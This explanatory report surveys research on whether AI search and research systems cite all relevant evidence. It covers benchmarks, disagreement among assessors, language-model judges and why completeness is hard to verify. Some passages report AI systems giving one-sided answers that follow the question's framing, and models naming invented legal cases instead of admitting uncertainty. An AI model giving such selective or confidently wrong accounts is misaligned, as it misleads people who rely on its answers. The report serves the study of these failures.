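If three passages report the same trial, a duty to cite every relevant passage requires three citations, while a duty to cite every distinct piece of relevant evidence requires only one. Citing all three takes the reader longer and may make the evidence look stronger than it is. A second trial with the same result, however, is separate evidence. If it is independent of the first and equally informative, the doctor would be right to raise their confidence from 80% to 94%.

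The duty to cite distinct evidence makes more sense for most readers, but it requires someone to decide which passages are equivalent. Two reports of one trial may agree about relapses while only one mentions that a third of the patients dropped out. If the reports were treated as equivalent, an answer could cite only the one that omits the dropouts.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) presents a benchmark of 6,211 question-answer pairs about 494 research papers. Each question concerns a single paper. For each question, the benchmark lists the sections an answer needs evidence from and, for each section, usually two or three quotations, any one of which is enough. To get full marks, an answer must cite at least one quotation from every required section. An answer that covers two of three sections scores 0.667.

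The benchmark originally had a single list of supporting passages and measured recall, the share of them that an answer cited. Imran and Solanky dropped this measure because it could not distinguish an answer that missed a whole section from one that chose a different valid quotation. Suppose a question requires two sections with three equivalent quotations each. An answer that cites one quotation from each section would have a recall of 2/6, or 33%. An answer that cites all three from only one section would have a recall of 3/6, or 50%, despite lacking half the evidence. Section coverage, the share of required sections that an answer cites, is 100% for the first answer and 50% for the second.

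For drug X, each trial could take the place of a section, and citing any one of the passages that report the trial would be enough. Trials that found no benefit would need their own entries. Otherwise an answer could still satisfy the rule by citing only favorable evidence.

The method depends on a good list of alternatives. For questions with a false premise, an early version of ResearchQA accepted only quotations from a prepared set of refutations. When the team began accepting any quotation that really appeared in the paper, scores rose by roughly 65 percentage points without any change in the models. The team attributes the entire difference to the measure. But the new test is also much easier, since a genuine quotation passes even if it is irrelevant, so the increase doesn't show how many good passages the original list had missed.

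### How assessors grade passages

Assessors usually work from a scale or a set of labels instead of a philosophical definition. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the TREC 2025 track, which uses long questions that cover several subjects. One is about the effects of sport on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business. Two OpenAI models divide each question into at most ten sub-questions, which people then review and edit. An assessor grades a passage by how many of the sub-questions it addresses.

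| Grade | Label | What the passage covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | Nothing related to the question |
| 1 | Related | General information that answers no sub-question |
| 2 | Relevant | One sub-question |
| 3 | Highly relevant | Two or three sub-questions |
| 4 | Perfectly relevant | Four or more sub-questions |

A passage about sport as a mirror of society received a 2 because it covered only the societal aspect of the question. Another passage received a 4 because it discussed subjects including college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport.

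The scale makes a vague judgment more concrete, but it measures how much of the question a passage covers, not how strong its evidence is. A passage reporting the largest trial of drug X might answer only one sub-question and receive a 2, the same grade as a passage about a tiny trial. A threshold of 1 would count much background material as relevant, while a threshold of 2 would exclude most of it. The organizers removed duplicate documents from the corpus, but two different passages that answer the same sub-question can both earn full credit. The notice about faulty batches would probably receive a 0 or a 1, because the scale has no grade for evidence that matters only in combination.

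*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that separate some of these cases. Professional annotators examined over 35,000 passages retrieved for 2,366 questions. They labeled 31.2% as answering the question and 26.4% as related information, which can add context but doesn't answer the question by itself. Another 7.8% were outdated, 8.0% were of unknown age and 26.6% were irrelevant. Background material fits the "related" label, but duplicates have no label. The closest label for a retracted study is "outdated", although a finding can be invalid without being old.

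The total against which completeness is measured depends on which of these categories count as relevant. If only passages that answer the question count, the total is about 11,000. Including passages with related information raises it to about 20,000, and including everything except the irrelevant passages raises it to about 26,000.

GaRAGe's instructions for contradictory evidence are more worrying. A passage must be current and correct to get the "answer" label, and annotators who find a contradiction must search the web to decide which answer is right. This is reasonable for a benchmark of factual questions, but annotators who applied it to drug X might decide that the drug works and deny the label to all 6 contrary passages. An answer could then omit those passages and still cite every passage that had the label. Relevance labels meant to expose one-sided answers must not depend on which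 side the assessor believes.

The annotators' own answers also don't cite every relevant passage. They labeled about 15 passages per question, and on average 8 or 9 of these answered the question or were related to it. Their comprehensive answers cited an average of 5 sources. They may have had good reasons to leave out repetitive passages, but careful human writers evidently don't think a complete answer has to cite every relevant passage.

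### How far people agree

Even with a written definition, assessors often disagree. Researchers commonly measure agreement by overlap:

overlap = passages that both assessors mark relevant ÷ passages that at least one marks relevant

If two assessors each mark 20 passages about drug X as relevant and have 10 in common, they have marked 30 different passages between them, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. It would be 1 if they chose the same passages.

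In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, a 2000 study of the reliability of TREC's collections, Voorhees describes individual assessments as "known to vary widely". *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeats the study on newer data and reports an overlap of only 0.15 between assessors' judgments. It gives earlier figures of 0.36 for Voorhees's experiment, 0.30 for one by Lesk and Salton in 1968, and 0.49 for one by Burgin in 1992.

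The lower figure may partly reflect how little the newer assessors knew about what the user wanted. Voorhees's topics had a title, a description of about 20 words and a narrative of about 65. The newer questions averaged about 8 words, with no further explanation. But the newer study used much shorter documents and a scale from 0 to 3 instead of a yes-or-no judgment, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

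As with lists of nuggets, disagreement matters much less for comparing systems. Voorhees (1998) reported very high correlations between system rankings based on different assessors' judgments. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* gives a Kendall's tau between rankings of 0.890 for Voorhees's study and 0.897 for the newer one.

### Language models as assessors

Human relevance judgments are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. The best evidence for this practice again comes from rankings of search systems. Upadhyay and colleagues had several models grade passages for 22 questions that NIST's assessors had also graded. The models' grades ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the human grades, with the same two systems first and second when the score covered the top 30 results. The rankings agreed less on individual questions.

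Individual automatic relevance grades agreed poorly with human ones. TREC invited research groups to submit automatic grades, and the best submission gave exactly the same grade as the human assessor 34% of the time. Its kappa was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance could account for about half of its matches. Another submission matched 32% of the grades but had a kappa of 0, no better than chance. A submission that used GPT-5 matched 29%.

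These results are not as bad as they look. Requiring an exact match on a five-point scale is strict, since a 3 instead of a 2 counts as a failure. The paper doesn't report how often a second human assessor would have matched the first on the same passages, and the older studies suggest the rate would be far below 100%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, the grades are not accurate enough to determine whether a particular answer has left out a relevant passage.

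A model can also rank systems well while consistently scoring them too high. When GPT-OSS 120B judged whether citations supported their sentences, one system's weighted recall was 0.68, compared with 0.41 when NIST's assessors judged them. Scoring every system too high hardly affects a ranking, but it matters a great deal if a rule sets a fixed pass mark.

Imran and Solanky found a similar problem with a model's judgments of completeness. A Gemini model rated eight systems from 1 to 5 on whether they addressed the key points of the expected answer, and all eight averaged between 4.57 and 4.98. Section coverage, which a program calculated by matching quotations, ranged from 64% to 96%. The two scores measure different things, since an answer can make a point without citing the right section. But a reader who saw only the model's ratings would have little reason to suspect that evidence was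 missing.

Using similar models to answer and to judge is circular. In ResearchQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, the expected answers and the lists of acceptable quotations. It was also one of the eight systems tested and had the highest section coverage. A program calculates coverage without a judge model, but the bias remains because the program compares each answer with quotations that Gemini chose. Imran and Solanky acknowledge that models from the same family may have a small advantage. No independent experts have checked a sample of the questions and quotations, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

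TREC has a milder version of the problem. GPT-4.1 helped write the sub-questions and was one of the models that graded passages, and the names of several submitted systems suggest that they used GPT-4.1 to write their answers. People edited the sub-questions and graded the same passages, which provides some protection. In GaRAGe, people labeled the passages, but GPT-4o was the only judge of whether answers were factual, and Sorodoc and colleagues warn that this could favor GPT models. GPT-4o received the highest score for addressing the user's request, but models from four other companies beat it on the combined score for factuality.

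Circularity is a particular problem when the aim is to detect omissions. If a model leaves out the notice about faulty batches because it fails to connect the notice to relapse, a similar model acting as judge may make the same mistake. The judge would then leave the notice off the list of relevant passages, and the answer's measured recall would be too high. Human assessors can also miss the connection, but they are less likely to do so for the same reason.

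### What disagreement means for 100% recall

A demand for 100% recall has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose judgments count. Suppose a system cites exactly the passages that one assessor considers relevant, and a second assessor marks the same number. The system's recall against the second assessor's list depends on the overlap:

recall = 2 × overlap ÷ (1 + overlap)

If a system reproduced one competent person's judgments perfectly and another competent person checked it, its recall would be about 53% with Voorhees's overlap of 0.36. Recall would be 46% with Lesk and Salton's figure and 66% with Burgin's, all far below a 100% requirement.

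To avoid omitting a relevant passage, the system could cite every passage that either assessor might accept. If two assessors each mark 20 passages and 10 of them are the same, it would have to cite 30, and a third assessor could add more. Requiring only the passages that both assessors accept would reduce the number to 10, but it could exclude evidence whose importance only one of them recognized. Either policy may be defensible, but the people who set the rule would have to choose one before anyone could say whether an answer complied.

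But disagreement about relevance doesn't excuse every omission. The answer about drug X cites none of the 6 contrary passages, so its recall of contrary passages would be 0% even if a second assessor accepted only 1 of them as relevant.

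## How much relevant evidence do AI answers leave out?

Researchers who check AI systems against a list of relevant items usually find that the systems miss about half of them, and often more. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant passages on the open web, so every study uses a substitute, such as facts planted in invented documents or the reference list of a published paper.

### Planted evidence

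In 2024, Laban and colleagues gave ten language models 92 summary tasks based on invented documents with insights planted in them. The documents that contained an insight counted as the relevant ones for it. Nine of the models could read all the documents at once, without a retrieval system. Seven of these nine scored below 20 out of 100 on a joint measure of coverage and citations. The other two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 21.0 and 37.8.

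Two people who wrote ten of the summaries scored 56.1, but they had an easier task. They saw only the relevant documents, about 15,000 tokens instead of 100,000, and had up to two hours for each summary. When the models also received a selection of the most relevant documents, the best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 44.6.

The low scores without retrieval came mainly from poor citation. When given every document, Claude 3 Opus covered 76.2% of the insights, slightly more than the people did, but its citation score was 22.3, compared with 73.9 for the people. A reader of its summaries would have learned most of the insights but not how many documents reported them.

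These models are now obsolete. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most of them newer, on the same 92 tasks and five other kinds of task, including programming. Performance was 39% lower on average when a simulated user revealed the instructions over several turns than when the model received them all at once. Models tended to commit to an early answer and rely on it too heavily afterward. This suggests that tests built on one complete question may overestimate how well AI systems perform in ordinary conversation, although the 39% average doesn't measure omissions specifically.

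### Commercial systems and their own sources

*DeepTRACE* reports an audit of nine public systems, with results as of August 27, 2025. Three were answer engines, one was GPT-5 with web search, and five were research modes, most of which search repeatedly and write a long report. The researchers asked each system 303 questions. Experts in various fields supplied 135, and the other 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. The ProCon questions leaned toward one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

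For citation thoroughness, the relevant items were the sources that each answer listed and that supported one of its statements.

| System | Sources listed | Citation thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | One-sided debate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 83.5% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 27.1% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
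| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 17.9% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 13.2% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 9.1% | 97.5% | 63.1% |

GPT-5 deep research cited nearly all the support available in its own sources, but more than half of its debate answers covered only one side. ProCon had arguments for both sides of these questions, so the one-sided answers left out relevant arguments for the other side.

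GPT-5 deep research also gave one-sided answers to questions that framed the same debate in opposite ways. It could evidently find material for either side, so its omissions depended at least partly on how the question was worded. The doctor asking about drug X might therefore get a different selection of trials by asking why the drug fails to reduce relapse.

The exact figures may be unreliable. GPT-5 deep research has the same score, 87.5%, on three different measures: thoroughness, the share of its statements that were relevant, and the share of its sources that were necessary. That would be a strange coincidence. However, the gap between thoroughness and balance is large enough that a modest error in any of the figures wouldn't eliminate it.

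### Reference lists and researchers' judgments

A paper's reference list is a ready-made record of what its authors thought worth citing. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) turned the titles and abstracts of 63 machine learning papers from 2025 into research questions. The relevant items for each question were the papers cited in the original paper, 17.7 on average. The corpus contained only 1,062 documents, including all the cited papers.

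The system used Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, to write a cited brief from the papers it retrieved. It cited about 40% of the papers on the reference list, or roughly 7 out of 18. When the model was given 1,500 characters of each paper instead of 400, the share of cited claims supported by their sources rose from 45% to 58%, but the share of listed papers it cited barely changed.

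Some of the missing papers may not have mattered. Authors cite work for many reasons, including to credit a dataset or software, and a short brief need not repeat every such reference. But the small corpus makes omissions look rarer than they would be in practice, because finding 18 papers among 1,062 is much easier than finding them in a research library.

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a larger corpus and a more demanding definition of relevance. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced their own projects or could have. This produced 894 questions about 207 computer science projects. Each question described what was known when the project began, and systems had to search a corpus of about 191,000 papers for the ones the researchers had named.

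The best retriever placed 48% of the credited papers among its top 20 results. An agent based on GPT-4.1 reached 42%, even though it could search repeatedly with a retriever that scored about 44% on its own. Claude Fable 5.1, the newest model tested, reached 51%, even though its training data may have included the finished projects.

The researchers' lists are not definitive either. In a small comparison on one project, coauthors picked out only 43–60% of the papers that the first author had credited. Two retrieval methods supplied the uncited candidates that researchers judged, and one used the same Qwen model that later scored 48%, which probably favors that model. The lists also omit any useful paper that the authors had not cited and neither method retrieved.

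### Facts and court cases

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that measures the facts in research reports instead of the citations. The relevant items are relationships between topics on Wikipedia. Claude Opus 4.8 selected groups of linked articles, wrote a broad research question about each group, and turned every link into a test of whether a report mentions the relationship. The benchmark has 144 questions and 44,102 tests, about 306 per question.

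The overall coverage score combines breadth across the subject with depth along chains of related facts. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the 16 agents tested, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%, and the lowest-ranked agent, based on Gemma 4 31B, scored 32.0%.

A good report could leave out many of 306 relationships that the question never named, so omitting them is less serious than omitting 6 contrary trials. The list also favors answers that rely on Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a research framework that searched only a saved copy of Wikipedia, though the framework also changed how the model worked. Claude Opus 5 may also have had a small advantage because a Claude model built the tests.

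In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested whether models could complete a list of legal citations from memory, without searching. They wrote questions of the kind a lawyer might ask, based on 1,000 recent opinions by American courts. For the completion task, they gave the model some of the cases cited in an opinion and asked for the others, which counted as the relevant items.

All 21 models failed badly. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had an F1 score of 6.35 out of 100. When models gave poor answers on this task and two similar ones, they nearly always named specific cases instead of admitting uncertainty. Even the 6.35 may overstate Claude's knowledge of the law. A model with just 1.5 billion parameters scored 4.54 on completion but only 0.06 when it had to produce the whole list, and legal knowledge is unlikely to explain that gap. These results are weak evidence about systems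 that search a legal database, but they show that a model cannot be trusted to fill gaps in its search from memory.

The scores from these studies measure different things and can't be averaged:

| Study | Relevant items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | Documents with a planted insight | Joint score of at most 37.8 without retrieval |
| *DeepTRACE* | Listed sources that support a statement | 9.1% to 87.5% of supporting links cited by the six systems in the earlier table |
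| Chaganti | Papers on a published reference list | About 40% cited |
| Kim and colleagues | Papers that researchers credited with helping their project | At most 51% in the top 20 |
| Huang and colleagues | Relationships taken from Wikipedia | Overall coverage of at most 57.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Other cases cited in a court's opinion | F1 score of at most 6.35, from memory |

Chaganti's figure is the closest to passage recall, although it counts papers instead of passages and comes from a very small model. None of the studies can show whether AI systems omit evidence against a claim more often than evidence for it, because none measures recall separately for the two. The debate questions in *DeepTRACE* come closest, but they test only whether both sides appear in the answer.

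### The stages of loss

A system can lose a relevant passage by never retrieving it, by retrieving it but not using it, or by using it without a citation. Passage recall is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

passage recall = share retrieved × share of those used × share of those cited

Suppose the system answering the question about drug X retrieved 10 of the 20 relevant passages, used 8 of them and cited 4. Its passage recall would be 10/20 × 8/10 × 4/8, or 20%. Citing all 8 passages it used would raise this to 40%, but recall could not exceed 50% unless the search found more of the relevant passages.

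In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, 18 of the 96 answers that reviewers checked had no support in the documents they cited. The system had failed to retrieve the necessary document in 15 of these cases, and had retrieved it but not used it in the other 3. Errors in looking up a single record came mainly from failed searches, while errors in applying several criteria to a patient's history came mainly from poor use of documents the system already had.

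### Evidence that is never retrieved

Searching for longer brings diminishing returns. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven research agents step by step on three sets of questions for which people had identified the relevant documents. The share of those documents the agents retrieved rose quickly in the first few steps and then leveled off. Later searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen. In one example, an agent continued for 23 rounds although the answer was available after 8.

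Soudani and colleagues responded with a controller that monitors how much new material each search produces and directs the agent to continue, change direction or stop. On one benchmark, it removed an average of 14 searches per question and slightly improved accuracy. That helps when the goal is to find one correct answer, but if an answer must cite every relevant passage, the agent can safely stop early only when no relevant documents remain to be found. An agent that keeps repeating similar searches may still be missing documents that different searches would find.

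Kim and colleagues similarly found that about half of the credited papers never appeared in any of an agent's searches. The first search, which used the question exactly as written, returned about two-thirds of the credited papers that did appear. The retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of the credited papers, and the agents found almost none of the remaining 30%.

One reason is that most of these agents search with embeddings. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the retriever returns the texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. Closeness usually reflects similarity of meaning. The notice about faulty batches of drug X doesn't mention relapse, so its vector could be far from that of the doctor's question, even though the notice discredits one of the trials.

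Geometry also limits which texts a search can return together. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and lies on a circle, with four documents at north, east, south and west. The two documents closest to any question are always neighbors on the circle, so a search for the top two can't return north and south together, or east and west. That rules out two of the six possible pairs. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers and allow far more combinations. But the model has to give each document a position before anyone asks a question, and it can't put every document near all the others that might be relevant to the same question.

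Rewording the question doesn't reliably improve recall. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 expand the research questions, which raised recall from 40% to 44% for questions about a project's central aim but lowered it from 42% to 37% for questions about a subfield. Recall fell to about 20% when they searched with invented abstracts of papers that might help. Papers the researchers had rejected were at least as similar to the question as those they had credited. This is partly a result of how the list was made, since many rejected papers were on it only because a retriever had ranked them highly.

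Embeddings are only part of the explanation. An agent that searched titles and abstracts for matching words found only 8% of the credited papers when it ran on GPT-4.1. With Claude Fable 5.1, a similar agent placed about half of them in its top 20, roughly as many as the agents that used embeddings. A stronger model may choose better search words, or it may have learned about the projects in training.

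### Evidence that is retrieved but not used

Agents also discard relevant papers after finding them. In *ScholarCatalyst*, the GPT-4.1 agent that used embeddings found 46% of the credited papers and kept about 40% in its top 20, so it lost relatively few. A deep research agent based on OpenAI's o3 found roughly half and kept about 34%. On one question, its first search returned two credited papers, ranked first and fifth, but it left both out of its final list.

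Better retrieval can move the loss to this stage instead of removing it. In a version of the laptop experiment, Chaganti gave the model every paper on the reference list and nothing else, and it still cited only about 60% of them. With ordinary retrieval, the search had found fewer than half of the listed papers, but the model had cited most of the relevant ones it was given. The experiment suggests that perfect retrieval would raise the share of listed papers cited only from 40% to 60%, at least for a model this small and briefs of about 1,500 tokens, although Chaganti concludes that better retrieval is the only remaining way to improve coverage.

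Giving the model everything didn't solve the problem in the myeloma study either. When researchers filled the model's input with a patient's documents and laboratory results, it agreed with the experts on 75.8% of questions, compared with 75.4% when it received only documents from repeated searches. An agent that planned its searches and followed instructions written for each type of question reached 79.6%.

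The order of the documents seems to affect which ones a model uses. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models with FullCite, a method that attaches a document's identifier and an exact quotation to each claim. For each question in a biomedical set, the models received an average of five documents that annotators had linked to it. The first two documents received 81.8% of the models' citations, compared with the 40% expected from an even spread.

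The later documents might have been less useful, but Laban and colleagues found that order affected scores even when the documents stayed the same. GPT-4o's joint score was 11.4 with the documents in random order and 24.1 with the relevant ones at the end. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the relevant ones at the beginning. If the 6 contrary passages about drug X were in the middle of the input, either model might have overlooked them even if it had no preference for favorable evidence. Newer and larger models may be less sensitive to order.

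### Evidence that is used but not cited

This stage is the hardest to measure, because the text of an answer doesn't show which documents influenced it. Claude 3 Opus covered most of the planted insights but didn't cite most of the documents that contained them. Each insight appeared in at least five documents, though, and the model needed only one to learn it, so it may never have used the others. GPT-5 web search cited less than a fifth of the support in its own sources, and it also may or may not have used the rest.

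The omission is clearer when a statement has no citation, provided the model had the evidence in its input. Yeginbergen and colleagues found that their models tended to omit citations when answering yes-or-no questions, even when the input included relevant documents. "Does drug X reduce relapse?" is a question of this kind.

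## Why is completeness harder to check than a single citation?

A doctor can check one citation about drug X by opening it and reading the passage. Checking that the answer cites every relevant passage is harder because the doctor would have to know about the passages it doesn't cite, and can't tell from the answer how many there are.

### The logical asymmetry

The argument has four premises:

1. The claim that a citation supports its statement is about one passage, which the reader can see.
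2. The claim that an answer is complete is about every passage in the corpus that the answer doesn't cite.
3. One relevant passage among the uncited ones refutes the claim of completeness.
4. No set of quotations proves it, because the same quotations could come from a corpus that contains other relevant passages or from one that doesn't.

It follows that nobody can establish completeness from the answer alone. The doctor also needs some information about the rest of the corpus.

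*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), which classifies methods of checking language models by what they guarantee, expresses the difference in two formulas. P(x) means that x has the property in question, and C is the set of items the system proposed.

correctness: for every c in C, P(c)

completeness: for every x, if P(x), then x is in C

For a completeness requirement, P(x) means that passage x is relevant, and C is the set of cited passages. Neither formula implies the other. The answer about drug X is correct because every passage it cites is relevant, but it leaves out other relevant passages. An answer that cited all 10,000 passages would be complete, but some of its citations would be irrelevant. Checking that 4 citations are correct means reading 4 passages, while confirming that no relevant passage is missing could mean reading the other 9,996.

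Yin gives an example from mathematics. An AI system had to find every value of a number *a* for which a function's maximum is 3, and it answered 2. A checker substituted 2 into the problem, confirmed that it worked and accepted the answer. But 0 also works. The checker could not catch the omission because it tested only the values it received. A program that solves the problem itself and compares the full set of solutions with the answer catches it.

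That remedy depends on having a method that generates every solution. Yin argues that a guarantee of completeness therefore holds only within a domain declared in advance, such as polynomial equations of degree 4 or less with real coefficients. Defining the domain as whatever the solver can solve would make the guarantee circular. For an AI answer, the domain is the corpus, which must also be declared in advance. Otherwise, a system could define its corpus as the passages it had cited, and every answer would count as complete.

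A claim of completeness says that no uncited passage is relevant. It has the same form as an example from Menick and colleagues, "No US President was ever an AI researcher", and one counterexample would refute either claim. The claim about presidents is much easier to check because fewer than 50 people have held the office and everyone agrees on the list, so a checker knows which biographies to read and when to stop. The same method would work for drug X, but with at least 200 times as many items. It would not work on the open web, where there is no list to work through.

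Menick and colleagues suggest handling negative claims through debate, in which a claim counts as supported if an opponent fails to produce evidence against it. But that failure means little unless the opponent would probably have found such evidence if it existed. Menick and colleagues add that statistical claims, such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", need a stronger procedure.

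This matters for any rule that tries to be more lenient by requiring, say, a passage recall of at least 90%. That is a statistical claim, and a single omission may no longer refute it. Known omissions only set an upper limit:

passage recall ≤ relevant passages cited ÷ (relevant passages cited + omissions found)

Suppose an answer must cite at least 90% of the relevant passages. If it cites 4 and a reader finds 1 it missed, its recall is at most 4/5, or 80%, so it fails. If it cites 18 and a reader finds 1 it missed, its recall is at most 18/19, or about 95%, so it might still comply. Guaranteeing that it complies is far harder. Even a reader who had found no omissions could leave at most 2 passages in the corpus unread, since both might be relevant and 18/20 is exactly 90%. Sampling requires much less reading, but it provides only an estimate, not a guarantee.

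### Why perfect judgment is not enough

A better reviewer doesn't remove the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, who are a different group from the LegalCiteBench researchers, consider a reviewer who never makes a mistake about whether an item belongs in a set. The reviewer works under three limits:

- It can ask only about items that it can name.
- It can ask about fewer items than the answer leaves out.
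- It doesn't know how many items belong in the set and has no other proof of coverage.

This reviewer can expose any wrong inclusion with one question, but it can't certify that nothing is missing.

The proof compares two possible corpora that differ only in whether one passage is relevant. Suppose an answer cites 4 of 10,000 passages, and the reviewer asks about all but one of the other 9,996 and learns that they are irrelevant. The answer is complete if the remaining passage is also irrelevant and incomplete if it is relevant. The reviewer gets the same replies in both cases, so it can't tell which corpus it is examining. Asking fewer questions leaves even more possibilities open.

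The result applies to people as much as to machines, but it is about certainty, and an omission would usually be very unlikely after 9,995 negative replies. Chen and colleagues also stress that a reviewer can still notice omissions. A specialist who remembers a trial in which drug X failed can immediately show that the answer is incomplete by naming that trial. A reviewer without that knowledge has to search for the trial, which the answering system was supposed to do.

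Reviewers are usually as unsure how many relevant passages exist as they are which passages are relevant. Knowing the number would help. A reviewer who knew there were 20 could tell that an answer with 4 citations is incomplete, though not which 16 are missing, and could stop searching after finding the twentieth.

### Judging the whole corpus

The result no longer applies if the reviewer can judge every uncited passage. A reviewer can therefore check completeness in a finite corpus, but this can take much longer than checking the citations. At one minute per passage, checking the four citations about drug X takes 4 minutes, while judging the other 9,996 passages takes about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks.

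A language model could read them much faster, but small error rates matter a great deal when nearly everything is irrelevant. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of relevant passages and wrongly flags 1% of irrelevant ones. The uncited passages include 16 relevant and 9,980 irrelevant ones, so the model would flag about 15 real omissions and about 100 irrelevant passages. Chen and colleagues give the general formula:

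precision = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of passages that are relevant, t is the share of relevant passages that the model recognizes, and f is the share of irrelevant passages that it flags. For drug X, precision is about 13%. The same model would have 99% precision on a test set in which half the passages were relevant, which would give a very misleading idea of its performance on the full corpus.

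A person could sort through the 115 or so flags in a couple of hours, but the missed passages are a bigger problem. If the model's errors are independent, it has a 44% chance (0.95^16) of recognizing all 16 omissions, so even this fairly accurate model would probably miss at least one.

Judging passages one at a time would also miss those that are relevant only in combination with others, such as the notice about faulty batches. Judging every pair is impractical, since a corpus of 10,000 passages contains almost 50 million pairs.

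Exhaustive checking is more realistic for a small corpus, such as a contract or a short medical record. But evidence suggests that language models overlook omissions even when they are given all the necessary text.

### Omissions in plain view

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software, and the two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6. No model scored above 40 on the software changes.

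The researchers also tested three of the models on finding inserted lines. The models scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the software changes, and their scores for finding omissions were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter* and would stand out in a poem or code. Models were also worse at finding omissions when a smaller share of the lines was missing, so a nearly complete document may be harder to check than one with large gaps.

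Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh the pieces of text in its input. A removed line leaves nothing in the copy for the model to attend to. When they marked each place where a line was missing, performance improved by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the markers also showed where the gaps were.

These scores are from 2025, and current models may do much better. A short program could also find every missing line by comparing the two versions, so a model that can run code shouldn't need to rely on reading them. Missing evidence about drug X is harder to detect because there is no complete version of the answer to compare with.

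Chen and colleagues tested reviewers that had no complete version to compare against. They prepared 240 answer keys, each listing words with a given meaning according to WordNet, a dictionary database. A model reviewed three versions of each key: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two right words removed. It could propose words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Ratio | Unneeded additions per correct key |
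|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 7.1 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 5.8 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 2.3 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught planted additions about six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also suggested far more words that the key didn't need. Some of those suggestions may have been good synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

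To avoid that problem, the team repeated the test with lists of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as whether a word contains a double letter. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see all 15 words. It caught 94.3% of the wrong inclusions, with a false-alarm rate of 64.0% for removals from correct keys. It restored 63.6% of the missing words, with a false-alarm rate of 54.4% for additions. Subtracting the false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 points could be due to chance. The logical asymmetry can't explain this result, because the reviewer could have found every error by checking each word on the list.

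If AI reviewers mostly remove things, reviewing an answer repeatedly won't make it complete. Deleting bad citations can raise citation precision but never passage recall. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in an educational product they ran, where a model reviewed answer keys written by models. Of the errors in the keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. But this is weak evidence, because the automated grader that classified the errors was inconsistent. When it regraded the same items, it confirmed only a quarter of its failing verdicts on questions of this type.

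### Omissions in medical notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. AI scribes draft a doctor's notes from a recording of the consultation, and a second model often judges whether the notes are accurate. Fox and colleagues took corrected notes from 112 consultations and made 495 flawed copies, each with one planted error. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or changed one in the other 202. The judge read the consultation transcript and the note.

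The experiment compared eight versions of the judge, which differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed copy below the corrected note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would produce 0.50. Results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed copy had added or changed facts, and from 0.50 to 0.63 when it left facts out.

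Four of the prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, so their poor results on omissions aren't surprising. But the four that also asked about completeness did little better, at 0.54 to 0.63. In practice, a judge also has no corrected copy to compare with the note. When the best of the eight prompts judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one, so its flags were almost useless.

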